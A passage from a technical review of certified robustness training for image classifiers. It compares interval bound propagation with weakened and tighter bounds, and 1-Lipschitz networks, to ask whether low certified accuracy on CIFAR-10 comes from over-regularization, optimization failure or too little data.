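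With t = 0 the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. With t = 0.1 it reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent good generalization.

The first of these results should not be too surprising, because dividing the scores of any network with a finite Lipschitz constant by that constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same predictions with smaller margins. The constraint matters only when the margins have to be large. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find such a function using real 1-Lipschitz layers. It leaves open whether this architecture could be both accurate and robust on new images, and Prach and Lampert found no value of t that was good for both.

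### CIFAR-100 and the max norm

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduces a 1-Lipschitz architecture with up to two billion weights and states that earlier 1-Lipschitz models often underfit even small datasets such as CIFAR-100. This claim concerns different conditions from Prach and Lampert's, which it appears to contradict.

Prach and Lampert's training figures all come from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but ten times as many classes, so the correct class has to outscore 99 others instead of nine. Prach and Lampert also trained for 3,000 passes, while Altstidl and colleagues give 800 as the default for the architecture in the study that Hu and colleagues cite. The near-perfect fit required turning off augmentation, which people don't normally do when they want the best test accuracy.

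A network can have enough capacity to fit 50,000 pictures robustly and still fail to do so under an ordinary training recipe, so both claims can be true. But Hu and colleagues give no training accuracies to support their claim of underfitting, and on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, underfitting accounts for only 7 of the 38 points of error even with augmentation. The claim is plausible for CIFAR-100 but still needs to be measured.

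The evidence for underfitting is better at a max-norm radius of 8/255. Altstidl and colleagues report that SortNet's clean generalization gap is 4.16 points with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and 12.89 points without it. Adding these gaps to the clean test accuracies gives clean training accuracies of about 57.5% and 69.0%. Certified training accuracy cannot be higher than these figures, because a certificate only counts if the network classifies the picture correctly.

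This is enough to bound how much of the certified test error is training error and how much is the gap between training and test error. With dropout, SortNet's certified test error is 60.3 points, of which at least 42.5 (70%) are training error and at most 17.8 are gap. Without dropout, it is 62.6 points, of which at least 31.0 (about half) are training error. By comparison, training error was less than a fifth of the total at 36/255 in the Euclidean norm.

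If Altstidl and colleagues recorded training accuracy while dropout or augmentation was active, these limits would loosen somewhat, because the finished network would fit its training data better than they recorded. Augmentation is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, since the 1-Lipschitz network with 93% certified training accuracy was also trained with it. But SortNet has a different architecture, so we can't attribute the contrast to the norm and radius alone.

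### ReLU networks

The over-regularization explanation was proposed for ReLU networks trained with IBP, but the training-set figures for these networks are missing. Mao, Balauca and Vechev certify only held-out images, which they describe as the convention in the literature. Mao, Müller and colleagues are a partial exception in their depth and width experiments, but they counted only the images that IBP itself could certify.

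Computing time is probably one reason. Training the MTL-IBP network for 2/255 took Mao, Balauca and Vechev 10 hours on one graphics card, and certifying the 10,000 test pictures took another 75. If training pictures take as long as test pictures, certifying all 50,000 would take more than two weeks. At 8/255 it would take a little over three days.

For a network trained with plain IBP, though, limited compute doesn't justify leaving out certified training accuracy, because at 2/255 the fast IBP bound certifies nearly as many images as the complete verifier does. Training code already computes this bound on every training image, so an experimenter would only have to record the result.

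Without these figures, nobody can split a ReLU network's test error into its two parts. Papers often present the networks' low test accuracy alongside the claim that IBP over-regularizes, but low test accuracy is consistent with both explanations.

The way researchers tune these networks provides some indirect evidence. Mao, Balauca and Vechev countered overfitting by matching training and validation performance, so at least some networks trained with IBP-based losses fit their training data noticeably better than new data. A network would not show this gap if the bound had restricted it too much to learn anything beyond the general pattern.

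The L1 penalties they ended up with vary in an informative way:

| Method | L1 weight at 2/255 | L1 weight at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.000001 | 0 |
| SABR | 0.000001 | 0 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.000003 | 0 |
| STAPS (a mixture of SABR and TAPS) | 0.000005 | 0 |
| PGD (adversarial training) | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |

At 2/255, adversarial training needed a penalty twenty times as large as IBP did, which makes sense if the IBP loss already provides much of the regularization. At 8/255, every certified method did best with no penalty, even though the published list of search values did not include zero.

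If Mao, Balauca and Vechev also applied their matching rule at 8/255, a penalty of zero means that training and validation performance already matched without a penalty. Certified training accuracy would then be only slightly above 35%, and underfitting would account for most of the error. This is the best available hint that ReLU networks at 8/255 behave like SortNet.

This is only weak evidence, for two reasons. First, they also tuned for certified accuracy. Even a small penalty lowers the certified accuracy of IBP at this radius, so they may have dropped the penalty even though a gap remained. Second, they don't say how they measured the performance they matched. If they used accuracy on augmented training images, the true gap could be larger than it looked.

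Some researchers also train for a larger radius than they test at, which adds regularization. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained their MNIST networks for a radius of 0.2 to test at 0.1, and for 0.4 to test at 0.2 or 0.3. Mao, Balauca and Vechev still double the training radius for MNIST at 0.1, and their best SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was trained for 3/255, but at 8/255 they don't increase the training radius. Extra regularization seems useful at small radii but unnecessary at large ones.

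In an older paper on IBP, *Rethinking Training Schedules For Verifiably Robust Networks*, Go, Byun and Kim argued that gradually increasing the radius during training makes networks overfit to the small radii they see early on, rather than to the training pictures, and that this can produce poor results even for a simple linear classifier. Their remedy, BatchMix, mixes several radii in each batch of training pictures, and it improved both IBP and CROWN-IBP (a variant that uses a tighter bound early in training) on MNIST and CIFAR-10. More pictures would not obviously help with this kind of overfitting. A network that has specialised in small radii should do badly at the target radius even on its training pictures, so it would count as underfitting.

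### Robust overfitting

A large gap between training and test accuracy can arise when training accuracy keeps rising while test accuracy either levels off or falls. In robust overfitting, test accuracy falls. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented this for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust training loss kept falling throughout training, but robust test error reached 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then climbed to 51.4% by the end, so stopping early would have made the final test error about 8 points lower.

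Altstidl and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four 1-Lipschitz architectures, two for each norm. Certified test accuracy was never more than half a percentage point higher at the best epoch (an epoch is one pass through the data) than at the last. They concluded that robust overfitting is not an issue for these methods.

The absence of a late decline in certified test accuracy is consistent with the 31-point gap in Prach and Lampert's network, because certified test accuracy can reach 62% and stay there while certified training accuracy continues to rise to 93%. (Prach and Lampert also call their result "robust overfitting", but they mean a good robust fit to the training data with poor generalization, whether or not test accuracy ever fell.) The absence of a decline is therefore little evidence of whether a network has enough data, and mainly means that early stopping won't help.

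Comparisons between separate runs are slightly less reassuring for the max norm. When Altstidl and colleagues doubled the training time of SortNet without dropout from 3,000 to 6,000 epochs, certified test accuracy fell from 37.44% to 36.50% and clean test accuracy from 56.09% to 54.81%. With dropout, certified accuracy fell from 39.72% to 39.05%. Comparing the best and last epochs of one run cannot reveal such a loss. But Altstidl and colleagues also warn that a different random seed can shift certified accuracy by half a point to a point, so these drops may be noise. Their largest Euclidean network did not lose accuracy when they tripled its training time (65.09% to 65.21%).

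Hu and colleagues report robust overfitting of yet another kind, in which certified accuracy falls as the network grows. On CIFAR-10 they compared LipNeXt networks with 64 million and 256 million weights:

| Weights | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

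The larger network is better at the usual radius. It is worse only at the two larger radii, and the difference at 72/255 is tiny. Scaling up further kept improving clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy, which the paper attributes to the small dataset.

Their explanation may well be right, and adding generated pictures to the training set did raise certified accuracy at every radius. But the table alone doesn't establish it. Higher clean accuracy with lower certified accuracy at large radii may just reflect a different trade-off between the two, as it did when Prach and Lampert changed t. Certified training accuracy would distinguish these possibilities, but Hu and colleagues publish only test results. If training accuracy rose at 108/255 while test accuracy fell, the larger network was overfitting, whereas if both fell, it had traded certified accuracy at large radii for clean accuracy.

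We found no epoch-by-epoch record of certified test accuracy for ReLU networks. Final results would not show a late decline in this accuracy if researchers took steps to prevent it. For example, Mao, Balauca and Vechev average the weights of their MTL-IBP networks over several points in training to help generalization.

In catastrophic overfitting, a network training against a one-step attack suddenly becomes vulnerable to multi-step attacks, while its robustness to the one-step attack remains high. This happens because the training attack no longer finds the worst perturbations. Despite its name, the problem is separate from ordinary overfitting, since the network would also fail against stronger attacks on its training pictures. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding an IBP-based loss can prevent catastrophic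 overfitting.

### Low training accuracy and capacity

If a ReLU network's certified accuracy on its training images were 40% at 8/255, further tests would be needed to show that the network is too small or that the bound leaves it too little freedom.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe the IBP computation as a second network of the same depth, because the lower and upper limits pass through the layers much as ordinary values do. The second network's inputs are the picture with ε added to every value and the picture with ε subtracted, and it classifies a picture correctly exactly when IBP certifies the original network on it. Certified training accuracy, as measured by IBP, is therefore the second network's ordinary training accuracy, and it can be low for any of the usual reasons, including bad optimisation.

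De Palma and colleagues provide a clear case of bad optimisation. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a short schedule from the adversarial training literature that lacks the usual precautions against exploding IBP bounds. Plain IBP training was not feasible there because its loss explodes at the start. They then compared two ways of mixing an adversarial loss A with an IBP loss B:

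MTL-IBP: (1 − α)A + αB

Exp-IBP: A^(1−α) · B^α

With the sum, IBP could certify almost none of the validation pictures, however they set α. With the product, it certified almost 20%.

The results differ because the two formulas handle an enormous B differently. In the sum, B swamps the adversarial loss and makes training unstable unless α is so small that B has hardly any influence. In the product with α = 0.1, halving B lowers the loss by about 7%, whether B is two or two million. The architecture and images were the same for both losses, so capacity cannot explain the near-zero result. On shallower networks with the usual precautions, the two losses perform about equally well.

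Optimisation problems can look like over-regularization. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that when a training bound is tighter but more complicated than IBP, the optimiser has trouble finding a good solution and shrinks the weights instead, which tightens the bound but over-regularizes the network. Someone who saw only the small weights and low accuracy might conclude that the bound excludes better networks, when training had merely failed to find them.

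Deliberate regularization also lowers the training score. Removing dropout from SortNet raised its clean training accuracy by about 11 points with the same architecture, so the network trained with dropout had unused capacity. The certified score depends on the verifier too, since IBP alone certifies almost nothing on an MTL-IBP network trained for a perturbation radius of 2/255.

Sometimes no network can fit the training data robustly, because a classifier can be robust at radius ε on two images from different classes only if they are at least 2ε apart. Prach and Lampert reduced CIFAR-10 to its last 1,024 principal components, which contain only 0.02% of the variance. An ordinary network still fitted 99% of the training images and classified 39% of the test images correctly. The 1-Lipschitz network certified none of the training images, because the differences between them had become too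 small.

One network that fits the training set robustly proves that its architecture has enough capacity for that set, but a failed training run doesn't prove that the architecture lacks it. Prach and Lampert settled the question of capacity for 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 by trying as hard as they could to overfit. No one appears to have published the same attempt for a ReLU network at 8/255, without augmentation or penalties and with thousands of epochs of training.

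## Does weakening the bound restore accuracy?

If the IBP loss excludes good networks, a weaker version should let training find them, and both clean and certified accuracy should rise. Both do rise on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 2/255, where the best methods recover about half of the clean accuracy that plain IBP training loses and certify more test images than IBP does. At 8/255, they recover a little clean accuracy but certify no more images than IBP.

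### Three weaker losses

Let U(x, r) be the loss that IBP computes for a box of radius r around the point x, and let A(x) be the loss at the worst perturbation of x that an attack finds. Plain IBP training minimises U(x, ε). SABR, MTL-IBP and TAPS each replace part of the interval computation with an attack.

SABR shrinks the box and centres it on the point x* that an attack finds:

SABR loss = U(x*, λε)

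The point x* must lie within (1 − λ)ε of the image so that the small box stays inside the full one. Setting λ = 1 gives plain IBP, and setting λ = 0 gives adversarial training.

MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives it less weight:

MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) · A(x) + α · U(x, ε)

TAPS splits the network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂. IBP computes a box Z that contains every possible output of f₁. For each wrong class i, an attack then searches Z for the point z at which that class does best against the correct class c:

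TAPS loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(mᵢ))

Here mᵢ is the largest value of f₂(z)ᵢ − f₂(z)_c that the attack finds, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. IBP overestimates the worst case in the first part of the network and the attack underestimates it in the second, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

The toy network from the first section, y = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, shows how much these changes matter. The correct class always leads by at least 0.5, but IBP's lower bound on this lead is −1.5, and SABR's is 0.5 − 2λ. The table gives the resulting losses for the values of λ and α that Mao, Balauca and Vechev found best on CIFAR-10 in CTBENCH.

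| Loss on the toy network | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True worst case | – | 0.47 |
| MTL-IBP, as tuned for 2/255 | α = 0.01 | 0.49 |
| SABR, as tuned for 2/255 | λ = 0.1 | 0.55 |
| MTL-IBP, as tuned for 8/255 | α = 0.5 | 1.09 |
| SABR, as tuned for 8/255 | λ = 0.7 | 1.24 |
| IBP | – | 1.70 |

A useless network that gives both classes equal scores has a loss of 0.69. With the settings for 2/255, the toy network's loss is lower than this, as it should be. With the settings for 8/255, its loss is still higher, so training on even these weakened losses would lead away from the toy network.

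TAPS doesn't help here. By the time its attack starts, IBP has already lost the dependence of both hidden neurons on the same x₂, so the loss is still 1.70. TAPS can only avoid the errors that later layers would add, and how much it avoids depends on where the network is split. Of the six ReLU layers in the usual seven-layer network, the attack handles five in the best setting for 2/255 and only the last one in the best setting for 8/255.

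At 2/255, Mao, Balauca and Vechev also weakened the losses in other ways. In SABR and STAPS, they multiplied the interval at every ReLU by 0.8, which over six layers cuts the final width to roughly a quarter. They also gave the clean loss 30% of the weight in SABR, and ran MTL-IBP's attack at twice the target radius, which makes the attack term count for more. At 8/255, the best settings used none of these changes.

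### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows test accuracies from CTBENCH for the seven-layer network. "IBP alone" is the share of test inputs that IBP certifies without a complete verifier. CROWN-IBP uses a tighter bound than IBP, so it is discussed below with tighter bounds.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | IBP alone, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
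| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 49.92% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 28.22% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 0.72% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, going from IBP to MTL-IBP adds 11.3 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of certified accuracy. Standard training reaches 91.27% clean accuracy, 23.8 points more than IBP, so MTL-IBP recovers nearly half of the loss. These gains are too large to be due to chance. Over three random seeds, certified accuracy averaged 55.32% for IBP and 64.00% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.68 and 0.37. Both accuracies also rise on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, at the smaller radius of 1/255. Clean accuracy goes from 26.77% to 35.97% and certified accuracy from 19.82% to 27.73%.

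These are test accuracies, but the over-regularization explanation is about training accuracy. By the identity in the first section, test error equals training error plus the generalization gap. Certified test error fell by 8.4 points, so certified training error must have fallen by 8.4 points plus any growth in the gap. Weaker regularization normally widens the gap, so the IBP network was very probably underfitting by at least 8 points, which a different loss could recover with the same images and architecture.

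At 8/255, MTL-IBP adds 5.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.1 points of certified accuracy. The certified averages over three seeds are nearly equal, at 34.99% and 35.23%. The share of images that withstand attacks also rises only slightly, from 35.48% to 36.02%, so there is no large improvement that the verifier fails to certify. By the identity, either training error and the gap both stayed about the same, or training error fell and the gap grew by the same amount. The first would mean that the weaker loss did little to let the network become more robust, and the second would point to a shortage of data. Distinguishing between them requires the training accuracies, which are missing.

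The six methods also fail on largely the same pictures. At 8/255, 5,206 of the 10,000 test pictures are certified for none of the six networks and 2,268 for all six. If the networks' failures were independent, the expected counts would be 766 and 18. Mao, Balauca and Vechev suggest that some pictures are intrinsically harder. That is plausible, but the overlap could also arise because all six losses contain an interval bound, or because all six networks were trained on the same 50,000 pictures. The overlap does show that different ways of weakening the loss don't help on very different pictures.

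### Does lower tightness go with higher certified accuracy?

Mao, Balauca and Vechev also plotted certified accuracy against propagation tightness. At the smaller radii (0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10), they report a perfect negative correlation between the two, and the best networks have a tightness close to zero. The table above shows a similar pattern at 2/255, where ranking the six methods by what IBP alone can certify gives the exact reverse of their ranking by certified accuracy.

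At the larger radii (0.3 and 8/255), tightness has no clear relation to certified accuracy. Networks with similar tightness can differ considerably in certified accuracy, and the best network isn't always the least tight. All the networks are much tighter than at the small radii.

The six methods are a small sample and differ in more than their tightness, so changing one setting within one method is a better experiment. Mao, Balauca and Vechev did this for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at 2/255, lowering the weight or size of the interval term step by step. Clean and certified accuracy both rose at first, as expected if the networks were over-regularized. Past a certain point, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell steeply, as expected when the network approaches adversarial training.

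At 8/255, weakening the bound appears to help only over a short range. The best SABR setting still propagates a box with 70% of the full radius, and SABR networks are almost as tight as IBP networks. The experiment at 8/255 therefore removed little of the restriction it was meant to test, and removing more lowers certified accuracy.

### Tuning across the whole trade-off

Each row of the CTBENCH table reports one network per radius, tuned mainly for certified accuracy. All these methods can trade certified accuracy for clean accuracy, so a comparison of single networks depends partly on the trade-off chosen for each. Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. They ran an automated search of 300 trials per method and radius over settings ranging from the learning rate to the attack,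 then certified the best candidates with a complete verifier.

For each CTBENCH result they picked a comparable network from their own fronts. Each cell gives clean and then certified test accuracy.

| Method | CTBENCH, 2/255 | Tuned front, 2/255 | CTBENCH, 8/255 | Tuned front, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
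| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

The main result at 2/255 still holds when both methods are tuned. MTL-IBP beats IBP by 10.7 points in clean accuracy and 8.6 points in certified accuracy. Another SABR network reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, recovering about 60% of the accuracy IBP lost. CROWN-IBP does much better than anyone had reported, so part of the apparent progress since then came only from better tuning.

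At 8/255, the one gain that CTBENCH found is much smaller on the fronts. Another point on the IBP front has 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy is only 1.6 points below that of MTL-IBP at almost the same certified accuracy, compared with a difference of 5.8 points in CTBENCH. All four methods contribute networks to the combined front at this radius, and IBP and CROWN-IBP are the best choice for high clean accuracy. These results support the conclusion that progress at larger radii has stalled.

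But "IBP" in these fronts isn't quite the method that CTBENCH tested. Kaulen and colleagues brought back the mixture with clean loss that Gowal and colleagues had used,

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · U(x, ε),

and let the search choose how κ changes as the radius grows during training. One of the resulting IBP networks for 2/255, with 75.26% clean and 54.29% certified accuracy, had a clean weight of about 0.9 or more throughout. Compared with the CTBENCH network, it gained 7.8 points of clean accuracy for 1.7 points of certified accuracy. This is another way of weakening the bound, and a very simple one. The better showing of the older methods therefore counts in favour of over-regularization as an explanation, even though it counts against the newer methods.

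Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in predicted accuracy each setting accounts for. The weight of the bound (κ for IBP and CROWN-IBP, λ for SABR, α for MTL-IBP) was highly important in nearly every case. So were the radius used in training and, for SABR and MTL-IBP, the strength or reach of the attack. The length of the early training phases also affected the trade-off.

The search could set λ and α anywhere from 0.001 to 0.5. In the listed MTL-IBP networks for 2/255, α is 0.001 or 0.002, at the bottom of the range. For 8/255, two of the three listed MTL-IBP networks have α at or just below 0.5, and of the three listed SABR networks, the one with the best certified accuracy has λ at the upper limit of 0.5. The search's SABR networks certify slightly fewer images than CTBENCH's at this radius, possibly because CTBENCH's best λ was 0.7, which was outside the search range.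 Good networks therefore need almost no interval loss at the small radius, while at the large one the search would probably have given it more weight if the range had allowed.

To save time, the search used incomplete verifiers to choose which networks to keep. At 8/255 these ranked the finalists almost exactly as the complete verifier did, but for MTL-IBP at 2/255 the rank correlation was only 0.33 over ten networks. Incomplete verifiers favour networks that are easy to bound, so the search at 2/255 may have missed less restricted networks that are even better.

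### Why don't tighter bounds do better?

One could also tighten the bound while keeping it a true upper bound, instead of mixing in an attack. If looseness causes the drop in accuracy, this should help too, but training with tighter bounds has often produced worse networks than IBP.

CROWN is a well-known tighter bound. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and then writes the network's output limits as linear functions of the input, so opposite effects can still cancel. In the toy network, each ReLU receives a value v between −2 and 2, and over that range ReLU(v) is at most (v + 2)/2. Substituting this for both ReLUs makes x₂ drop out:

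y ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 0.5 − x₁

The lower limit is therefore −0.5, compared with −1.5 for IBP and a true minimum of 0.5. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that needs less computation, using IBP for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the final output.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same networks with five different bounds. Their tightness score measures how well a bound certifies one ordinary network over a range of radii, and a higher score means a tighter bound. This score is unrelated to propagation tightness, which describes a network. DeepZ encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines, and hBox is a slightly refined version of IBP.

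| Training bound | Tightness score | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one bound is strictly tighter than another, the best network for the tighter bound certifies at least as many images. The tighter bound certifies every image that the looser one does on the looser bound's best network, and the tighter bound's own best network must do at least as well. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but still gives worse results, so they conclude that gradient descent must be failing to find the good weights. They attribute this failure to the bounds' discontinuity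 and sensitivity.

Their example of discontinuity is a network with one adjustable weight w:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1

As long as w is at most 1, the smallest possible y is exactly 1. CROWN chooses between two lines under the ReLU, taking the one that leaves the smaller area. For w at or just below zero, it picks the flat line, and the lower bound on y is 1. For w just above zero, it picks the sloping line, and the bound drops to w. So the bound jumps from 1 to almost 0 while the network hardly changes. Suppose we train to reduce this bound, starting from w = 0.5. Gradient descent moves w towards zero, but a step past zero raises the bound to 1. The gradient there is zero, so training does not move w back.

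Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound becomes when the weights change. If the first layer's weights move by δ along the gradient, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. With DeepZ or CROWN, the bounds are ratios of polynomials, whose degree can be up to 6M² in a network with three linear layers of M neurons each, or 60,000 for M = 100. The actual degree may be lower, but such functions can have many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

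The table is weak support for this account because every bound except IBP has at least one of the two defects, so any theory that singled out IBP would fit equally well. A more controlled experiment gives better evidence that discontinuity harms training. Jovanović and colleagues took IBP, widened its intervals by up to a fixed amount, and added artificial jumps. For one amount of widening, the version with the fewest jumps certified 81.8% of MNIST test images. With 100 times as many jumps the figure was 79.9%, and with 1,000 times as many it was 57.0%, with large differences between runs. Jumps can therefore do serious harm at comparable tightness, though it took a great many of them. In the continuous version, widening the intervals further reduced certified accuracy from 85.4% to 13.4%, so tightness does matter when the loss is otherwise well behaved.

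Lee, Lee and colleagues tracked the loss during training in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*. Training loss is relevant because the theorem about tighter bounds concerns one fixed set of images, whereas the accuracies above come from test data and could reflect poor generalization. On CIFAR-10, with a target radius of 8/255, training begins with small radii. At that stage the tighter bounds had lower losses, as expected: 0.85 for CAP (equivalent to DeepZ) and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP, against 1.64 for IBP. By the end, when the radius had reached its target, the order had reversed and IBP had the lowest training loss of the three. So the networks trained with tighter bounds fit their training data worse, even as measured by their own bounds. This underfitting isn't caused by the restriction on what the network can express.

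Lee and colleagues trace it to a rough loss surface. Tighter bounds are linear functions of the input whose slopes depend on the network's weights. Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the gradient of the loss can change between training steps, and this limit grows with how quickly the slopes change. IBP's slopes are always zero, so the terms that depend on slope changes vanish. An upper limit doesn't show that the other methods have rough surfaces, but they also measured the loss along the gradient direction and found that it varied far more for CAP and CROWN-IBP than for IBP.

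They then designed a bound about as tight as CROWN-IBP but with smoother slopes. Its test error was 70.92%, compared with 73.19% for IBP and 75.82% for CROWN-IBP. This suggests that tightness can help even at 8/255 once the surface is smooth. However, assuming that these errors count uncertified pictures as wrong, the IBP baseline was weak by current standards, since the IBP network in CTBENCH leaves only 64.72% of test pictures uncertified.

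### Smoothing the loss

If a rough loss surface is the problem, one can try to smooth it without touching the bound. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss L at the weights θ by its average over random nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + η), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

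Unless L grows extremely fast, the averaged loss provably has no jumps and is differentiable everywhere. In the one-weight example, the limit at w = 0 becomes about one half instead of jumping from 1 to 0. The noise must be large enough to remove the false dips but small enough not to flatten the real ones.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network, so Balauca and colleagues try two approximations. The first, PGPE, measures the loss with random noise added to the weights and again with the same noise subtracted, then moves the weights in the direction that gave the lower loss. It never computes a gradient of the bound and handles jumps correctly, but it needs hundreds of loss evaluations per step, and some runs took over a week on eight graphics cards. The second, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights and is up to 40 times faster.

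The clearest evidence of optimization failure comes from a network with 1,100 weights that Balauca and colleagues trained on MNIST at radius 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent on the CROWN bound gave 68.47% certified accuracy. With the same architecture, images and bound, PGPE gave 85.00%, which was also better than the 82.46% from ordinary IBP training. PGPE started from an adversarially trained network, which may account for part of the difference, but either way, much better weights existed and the ordinary run did not find them.

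Only RGS is practical for larger networks. The next table shows clean and certified test accuracy for a five-layer network on CIFAR-10. Balauca and colleagues call the tight bound DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN.

| Training of the five-layer network | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92 / 45.36 | 41.05 / 29.12 |
| MTL-IBP | 67.03 / 53.81 | 44.53 / 29.62 |
| CROWN | 65.43 / 53.16 | – |
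| CROWN with RGS | 67.88 / 54.91 | 40.10 / 25.25 |
| CROWN with RGS, started from the IBP network | – | 41.66 / 29.25 |

At 2/255, CROWN with smoothing beats every other method tested on this network. Plain CROWN training already raises certified accuracy by 7.8 points over IBP, and smoothing adds another 1.8. The tighter bound therefore gives better results in this comparison, as the over-regularization explanation predicts, and the paradox does not appear. In a wider five-layer network, the smoothed version reaches 72.64% clean and 59.34% certified accuracy, against 70.60% and 56.36% for MTL-IBP. CROWN is too computationally demanding to use on the seven-layer network.

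It is also unclear how RGS helps. In the one-weight example, the slope is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so averaging the slopes gives one half and misses the drop. The properly smoothed loss has a steeply negative slope at that point. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the right gradient when the loss has jumps. Its benefit may come from evening out small irregularities, in which case these results are better evidence about sensitivity than about discontinuity.

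At 8/255, CROWN certifies 3.9 points fewer than IBP even when smoothed with RGS, and starting from a finished IBP network improves on that network by only 0.13 points. Balauca and colleagues suggest that networks for large radii need strong regularization to be certifiable at all, and that CROWN provides too little of it. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well. Attacks fail on 25.93% of the test pictures for the smoothed CROWN network, and the verifier certifies 25.25%, so at most 0.7% of the pictures are robust but uncertified. The network is therefore less robust than the IBP network, not just harder to certify, and poor optimization or poor generalization would explain that better.

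### Why the radius matters

Results with CROWN-IBP depend on the radius in the same way. In CTBENCH, its certified accuracy is 1.1 points higher than IBP's at 2/255 and 2.7 points lower at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues searched over the weight given to the tighter bound at the end of training. High weights worked best at 2/255, and the network with 60.94% certified accuracy kept the tighter bound at full weight throughout training. At 8/255 the weight had to fall almost to zero, so training finished on nearly plain IBP.

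The evidence is therefore strong that, at 2/255, IBP over-regularizes the network and lowers its accuracy. Shrinking the box, giving the interval term less weight and using a tighter bound each raise both clean and certified accuracy without extra data. These experiments don't show how much of the remaining error comes from having too few training images.

At 8/255, none of the interventions raises certified accuracy over a well-tuned IBP baseline by more than the noise between runs. This doesn't show that IBP's restriction is harmless, because the weakened losses that work best at this radius remain close to IBP, and the tight bounds that would lift the restriction are the hardest to optimize with gradient descent. Each attempt to reduce over-regularization therefore causes optimization failure, which makes the two hard to separate.

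A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation at 8/255 either. With the same training images and architecture, the stronger variant of adversarial training withstands attacks on 42.48% of the test images, but no certified ReLU network in CTBENCH exceeds 36.11%. A better attack might lower the 42.48%, but unless it removed most of the difference, the training images are enough to learn a more robust network than certified training currently finds at this radius.

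## What does theory say about how many examples robust learning needs?

Theorists study how many examples robust learning needs by using artificial distributions that are simple enough for proofs. They can't calculate the number for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs. For some of the artificial distributions, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm.

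Most of the theorems are about robustness and do not involve certificates. But certified error cannot be lower than robust error, so a theorem that robust learning needs at least n examples also applies to certified training. A theorem that n examples are enough applies only if the resulting classifier is also certifiable.

### The Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, started from an observation about adversarial training. Their network fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but withstood attacks on only 47% of the test pictures. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so the failure to generalize was mostly a failure of robustness. To see whether a shortage of examples could cause this, they analysed a model with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An example x consists of d numbers:

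x = yθ + σg

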